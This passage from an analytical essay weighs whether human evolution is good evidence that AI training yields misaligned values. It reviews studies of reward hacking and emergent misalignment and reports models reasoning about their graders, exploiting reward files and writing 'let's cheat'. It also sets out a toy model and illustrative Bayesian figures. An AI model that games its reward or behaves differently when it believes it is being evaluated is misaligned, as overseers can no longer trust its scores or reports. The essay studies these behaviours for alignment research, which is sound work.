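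Perhaps such varied training taught the models a set of tricks, whereas narrower training would have taught them that they were cheats. Perhaps the documents in the other experiments made "reward hacker" into a type of character. One commenter suggested that the misalignment might be conditional and that the tests lacked the cues that trigger it. Another said that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking had all failed and so went unpublished. If that is right, the published studies overstate how often reward hacking leads to it.

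These results can't tell us how often ordinary training produces misalignment, because the researchers were looking for it and used environments that rewarded cheating. Still, two large models learned to cheat thoroughly and showed almost no wider change, and anyone who predicts bad values from imperfect rewards has to explain why. The evolution argument is as consistent with these two models as it is with the Llama models.

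### Thinking about the grader

In 2025, Turner conceded that pretraining could supply thoughts about reward for reinforcement learning to strengthen. He added that the question still depended on evidence, some of which has since appeared.

Pretraining text can affect how much a model hacks its rewards. Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude, the company's model, tends to do this but contained no examples of it. The models then hacked more or less depending on how the documents described Claude. In another experiment, researchers taught a model about errors in the systems that score AI answers, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model began to exploit the others too, including some that had never brought it any reward. A model can therefore learn to aim for whatever it predicts will score well, at least when someone deliberately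 trains it to.

Something in that direction has also happened in ordinary development. OpenAI found that o3 and later models reasoned more and more about how a task was scored or supervised during reinforcement learning for capabilities. OpenAI calls this reasoning *metagaming*, and it increased in alignment tests, ability tests and games. As noted in a discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the increase in o3 came before safety training, so safety training can't have caused it. The finished o3 scored lower in that environment than versions from the middle of its training, so safety training may have removed some of the tendency or taught the model to show less of it.

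A model can reason about a grader without wanting its approval, just as a student who asks what will be on the exam may love the subject. OpenAI's researchers say that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and they saw very little successful reward hacking over the same period. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a hostile reading of their transcripts, singles out one in which o3 was answering a question from a test of situational awareness, which measures how well a model understands its own circumstances. Such a question more or less invites the model to think about being tested.

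A toy mathematical model from 2026 shows when reinforcement learning might turn occasional thoughts about reward into a habit. Suppose an AI system reasons about its score in a fraction *p* of its attempts. Those attempts earn *s* on average, and the others earn *l*, so its expected reward is

$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

Training can increase *R* by making such reasoning more common or by improving the system's ordinary skill at the task. (It can also make the system better at reasoning about reward, but this is slow while *p* is small.) If each quantity depends on a logit of its own, and all of them are equally easy to learn, the gradient changes the logits of *p* and *l* at the rates

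$$p(1-p)(s-l) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-p)\,l(1-l)$$

A system might reason about its score in 1% of attempts, and score 0.6 when it does and 0.3 otherwise. Training then increases this reasoning at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.003, and improves ordinary skill at a rate of 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.21, which is about seventy times as fast. By the time ordinary skill has caught up, the system still reasons about its score in only about 1% of attempts, and doing so no longer raises its score.

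Now suppose the same system is trained on a hundred kinds of task. Suppose also that reasoning about reward, and skill at it, carry over completely from each task to the others, while ordinary skills don't carry over at all. The habit then gets a hundred small pushes at once, about 0.3 in total, while each ordinary skill still gets only 0.21. With these numbers, the habit takes over. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more kinds of task are needed for it to take over.

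Turner's 2022 and 2025 positions differ in the value of *p*. If thoughts about reward are very rare early in training, almost no amount of variety will make them common. Pretraining supplies some of these thoughts in advance, so less variety is needed. But the toy model assumes a clean division between reasoning about reward and everything else, and its author warns against taking the details seriously until someone has measured these quantities in small experiments. Many other skills also carry over between tasks, including arithmetic, which is not reward-seeking.

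Yudelson and Ivanov's models are a rough test of the idea, since they trained on many different tasks. Both models sought reward more than they had before training, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But they did this mainly on programming tasks or where the scoring was obvious. In one maze, the models could find the file that determined the reward. They usually didn't look for it, though the few times one did, it exploited the file successfully. A system with a strong general desire for reward would have searched harder. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that their models had mostly learned a wide range of tricks and a mild preference for using them. They add that almost all their tasks involved software, and that longer or better training might have produced something more consistent.

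Even a consistent reward-seeker could want any of several things. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports signs of reward-seeking in some current models, but distinguishes between systems that want reward for the whole task, systems that want their present action reinforced, and systems that want to be deployed. The first two behave identically when training gives a single reward at the end of each task. If actions are rewarded separately, only the first has a reason to give up reward for one action to increase the total. To separate motives from habits, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give a model contrasting beliefs by training it on documents. The reasoning behind such a test is that a reward-seeker should change its behaviour when it believes that something else earns reward, whereas a system that likes the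 task for its own sake has no reason to.

The evolution argument did not predict any of this. People don't aim at genetic fitness, so by analogy we should expect a trained system not to aim at reward. A system that really did seek reward would therefore be an exception to the likelihood claim, but it would not reassure developers whose rewards are faulty.

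## Decide how much weight the analogy keeps

The evolution argument predicted few of the results with trained models, but it could still deserve some weight, especially in forecasts about systems nobody has built yet. How much depends on what makes an argument from analogy good or bad.

### Likenesses, differences and causes

In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds with a chemical structure similar to morphine's. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S shape, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and eventually people showed that it did. The philosopher Thomas Reid had less evidence for his analogy in 1785. He noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons, so he thought it reasonable to suppose that living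 creatures might inhabit them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out analogical arguments in a type of table that the philosopher Mary Hesse used in 1966, with one column for features of the familiar case and another for features of the case in question. The rows show the known likenesses and differences between the cases, and each column shows how the features of one case are connected. Hesse required that the cases share some observable features, that these be causally linked in the familiar case to the feature we want to infer, and that no known difference remove anything essential to that link. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat with a flowing fluid. In Hesse's view, this comparison became unacceptable once they discovered that the total amount of heat can change, because a constant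 total was central to the theory of fluid flow.

Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks these conditions are on the right track but too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted electricity. It was a good argument, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction. Bartha requires only that, in the familiar case, the shared features be clearly connected in some way to the inferred one. The new case must also have no *critical* difference, meaning one that would break this connection.

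A similarity can count against an analogy's conclusion, so we can't judge the analogy's strength by counting similarities. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica. But cold makes life harder, so this extra similarity doesn't make life on Mars today more plausible than life on ancient Mars.

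To apply Bartha's test to evolution, we need to know why people don't aim at genetic fitness. Both sides of the debate have suggested causes, and AI training shares some of them more fully than others.

| Possible cause of the human mismatch | Does AI training share it? |
|---|---|
| Selection acts on behaviour, so motives that lead to the same behaviour do equally well. | Largely. Training can't tell motives apart by reward when they earn the same amount. |
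| No early human had the concept of genetic fitness. | Mostly not, for language models. They learn about reward and about people's wishes in pretraining. |
| Offspring arrive long after the actions that helped to produce them. | Partly. Some rewards come only at the end of a long task, but developers can add feedback along the way. |
| Selection adjusts the genome, and every brain starts learning again from birth. | Not in ordinary training, which adjusts the network itself. |
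| Surroundings changed faster than selection could respond. | Partly. Models meet new situations in use, but developers can retrain them. |

Evolution and AI training are most alike in that both select on behaviour. But dog breeders also selected on behaviour, and they got the friendly dogs they wanted, so this similarity can't by itself explain why humans ended up so far from aiming at fitness. Other causes help explain that, including that our ancestors had no concept of fitness and that each generation had to start learning afresh. AI training differs most from evolution in these other causes. The analogy is therefore strong if selection on behaviour mostly explains the human outcome, and weak if these other causes do.

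### Four uses of the human case

Alignment writers use human evolution to refute a general rule, suggest hypotheses, explain the alignment problem to newcomers, and provide evidence about what training will produce. Some of these uses require a closer analogy than others.

Turner used evolution to refute a rule, and his counterexample works even if natural selection is nothing like AI training. In Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimist attacks much the same rule, which he calls naïve mirroring. Besides human evolution, he cites two cases of deliberate selection. Selecting insects for small populations led them to eat larvae instead of breeding less, and selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced aggressive hens that reduced their neighbours' laying. The optimist agrees that naïve mirroring is dumb, but she thinks these results would surprise only a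 breeder who hadn't considered what they were really selecting for, and that engineers can learn to predict what a given kind of training will produce.

A hypothesis needs only enough support to be worth testing, and Darwin used the breeding of domestic animals for this purpose. He wrote in 1860 that the analogy, together with what was known of the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and that he would then test whether the hypothesis explained a large number of facts. Similarly, the human taste for sugar is a reason to look for AI systems that pursue things which used to accompany reward, such as the game-playing network that collected useless keys. An analogy can also send researchers in the wrong direction. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and searched the light from atoms for patterns like musical harmonics,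 but quantum theory later explained the light in an entirely different way.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects even to using evolution as a teaching aid. It argues that if the analogy isn't accurate enough to establish a conclusion about AI, newcomers who accept the conclusion because of it will only think they understand. When a friend asked for a better analogy, the author had none, and compared the request to asking what motion in space is like if it isn't like motion through air. Nothing in daily life is like motion in space, so people have to learn it directly.

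This seems too strict, since an illustration can be useful for making one point without being accurate in every respect. The human case shows vividly that a process can reward one thing and produce a creature that wants another. But a newcomer who hears about condoms may also conclude that AI values will end up far from the intended ones, which is a much stronger claim. The example of the robot trained only with red bins illustrates the first point and is less likely to suggest the second.

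### When to drop a comparison

Using evolution as evidence is the most demanding of the four uses, and Pope thinks it fails completely. Discussing predictions of a sudden leap in AI abilities, he argues that if we understand the mechanism behind an outcome in human evolution, and that mechanism doesn't apply to AI development, we have no reason to mention evolution in our forecasts, even as an illustration. He then argues the same way about values.

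Pope imagines engineers who want to build reliable cars. Someone warns them that their cars may explode, because cars from a company called EVO-Inc. sometimes did. The engineers investigate and find that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc. and used armed landmines as hubcaps. Pope argues that other carmakers can learn almost nothing from this and would be wrong to infer that cars have a general tendency to explode.

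A critic replied that this standard would rule out most arguments from a *reference class*, a group of past cases used to estimate a new one. Forecasters often understand why a past case turned out as it did, and the exact mechanism rarely applies to the new case. The critic also imagined a different history, in which civilisation took millions of years to develop and people consciously pursued genetic fitness. Anyone who knew of that history would surely expect something different from AI, so our actual history must be evidence too. The critic also argued that if EVO-Inc. had dominated the market and built the world's best cars until recently, its landmines would show how far we can trust successful companies to notice obvious dangers.

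Pope's rule is sound when both of its conditions hold. Whether they do is disputed, and depends on how we describe the mechanism. The critic of Pope's conditions for repeating the human case asked why it would matter whether anyone built the inner learner deliberately, and why that learner would need a billion times more optimization power than the outer process instead of just enough to escape control. AI training lacks the mechanism if that means a billion brain updates followed by death, but has it if that means an outer process that scores a learner by its results and has no access to the learner's aims. The human mismatch may also have had several causes, in which case ruling out one doesn't rule out the rest.

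The critic also noted that Pope often cites similarities between people and AI systems when they support optimism, although differences between them would be easy to list too. Pope has a reason to treat this comparison differently from the one with evolution, since he thinks a brain's learning resembles AI training much more closely than natural selection does, but his preferred comparison still has to pass the same test.

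### A general theory of proxy failure

Pope's opponents would have a stronger case if a single well-supported mechanism covered both evolution and AI training. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) proposes a candidate called *proxy failure*. It opens with an example from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid for every dead rat, and later for every rat's tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but people soon noticed live rats without tails, and some residents were breeding rats for the reward.

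A *regulator* with a goal rewards or selects *agents* according to a proxy for that goal. John and colleagues argue that there is pressure for the proxy to drift away from the goal when the regulator's feedback has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that don't serve the goal equally well. This can happen without anyone cheating on purpose. For example, females of some fish species prefer redder males, apparently because certain red pigments indicate health, and some males have evolved the ability to make a different pigment that may take fewer resources to produce.

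AI training meets both conditions, since rewards determine which behaviour becomes more common and there are usually many ways to earn them. John and colleagues leave a full analysis of AI to others, but their theory gives developers good reason to expect trouble from a reward that measures the wrong thing.

The evolution argument mainly concerns a different gap, between what training rewards and what the system ends up valuing. The CoinRun network, for instance, learned the wrong goal from a reward that measured exactly what the researchers wanted. We could stretch the theory to cover this by treating success in the training levels as a proxy for success everywhere. John and colleagues point out that any proxy reflects only a limited set of environments. But the theory would then add little to the familiar warning that behaviour may change in new surroundings.

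The theory also doesn't predict how large the drift will be. John and colleagues say that pressure towards failure doesn't guarantee failure, and that nobody has rigorously tested their hypothesis that more complex systems are more prone to failure. They expect less drift when something also selects among the regulators. For instance, a company whose targets reward useless work loses money and may go bankrupt. An AI developer whose rewards produce bad models has a similar reason to change those rewards, if the faults are visible.

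Commentators disagreed about how unified these cases are. *Animal welfare science, performance metrics, and proxy failure* (2024) accepts the case for a single phenomenon. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, stresses what is peculiar to brains. What a brain finds rewarding goes out of date when circumstances change, and natural selection takes generations to correct it. He suggests that such a correction may be under way for alcohol, because some populations have a gene that makes drinking less attractive. If slow correction explains much of the human mismatch, AI training differs in a critical way, because a developer can change a reward in an afternoon.

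In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) treat each human goal as a proxy for fitness. In their view, these goals serve fitness better when they balance one another than when a person pursues one to excess, as in addiction. This is a reason to worry about any AI system with a single dominant goal, but it doesn't help predict whether training will produce such a system.

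### An illustration with invented numbers

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how the doubt about a shared mechanism reduces the weight of the human case. Let *H* be the likelihood claim, that training usually produces a system that doesn't pursue its training objective. Let *E* be the fact that humans don't aim at genetic fitness. Then

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

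All the numbers here are invented. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident in the likelihood claim. They think evolution's outcome had a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. Their confidence rises to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.45}{0.70} \approx 64\%$$

This assumes that whatever produced the human outcome also operates in AI training. Now suppose there is only a 20% chance of that. If the mechanism isn't shared, the human outcome has a probability of 0.7 whether or not the claim about AI is true. The two probabilities become

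$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.74 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.66$$

and confidence rises only to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.66), or about 53%.

| Chance that the mechanism is shared | Confidence after considering humans |
|---|---|
| 100% | 64% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 0% | 50% |

Pope's rule corresponds to the bottom row, where the human case has no effect. His critic's imaginary history also fits this calculation. With a 20% chance of a shared mechanism, finding that humans did aim at fitness would have lowered confidence to about 43%, so finding that they don't aim at it must raise confidence a little. Pope and his critic can both be right about the logic and still disagree about which row applies.

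The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions calculations like this because a single proposition may not capture everything in an argument from analogy. Here *E* is only a fact about people, so the estimated chance that the mechanism is shared has to account for all the difficult questions about similarities and differences. The calculation may also count the evidence twice, since most people who hold a view about AI already know that humans use contraception, and their starting figure may already reflect it.

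### Evidence about one war and about the next

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* also argues for setting evolution aside because we now have better evidence. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, which is a reasonable starting point for a guess about the next war. But it would be absurd to infer from this that the Russo-Ukrainian war has had fewer than a million, because even poor evidence about that war outweighs anything we know about wars in general. The essay allows that broad analogies may have belonged in a best guess about AI in 2005, but argues that they no longer do because researchers can observe how trained systems behave in situations unlike their training.

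Suppose, continuing with the invented numbers, that an experiment gives a result four times as likely if the likelihood claim is true as if it is false. This result alone raises confidence from 50% to 80%, and adding the human case, with a 20% chance of a shared mechanism, raises it to 82%. If the experiment points just as strongly the other way, confidence falls to 20% without the human case and 22% with it. Real experiments on trained models have been less decisive than this, but they measure the process that the claim is about.

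They measure it in present systems, though, and the distance claim is about far more capable ones. Pope's critic objected that relying on experiments with today's models assumes their results will carry over to dangerous systems, which is the point in dispute. But someone estimating the casualties of the next war would give recent wars more weight than ancient ones, and today's models are like the recent wars. Human evolution is a better guide than today's models only if future systems will resemble humans in ways that these models don't.

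The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* thinks they will, because humans are the only known case in which an outer optimization process produced a general intelligence. He points out that early humans, too, would have seemed good at spreading their genes. The optimist replies that aliens watching those early humans could have predicted that their civilised descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. She also thinks developers have far more control than natural selection had. Natural selection depends only on which genes spread, while developers can train a model on billions of examples of the output they want, which leaves much less room for strange drives.

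That is a critical difference in Bartha's sense, and it is clearest in pretraining. The optimist, like Pope in 2023, assumes that only a little reinforcement learning follows pretraining. Developers now use much more, often on long tasks where the only feedback is whether the final result passed a test. This training leaves more room for unintended motives and is closer to natural selection than the training she assumes.
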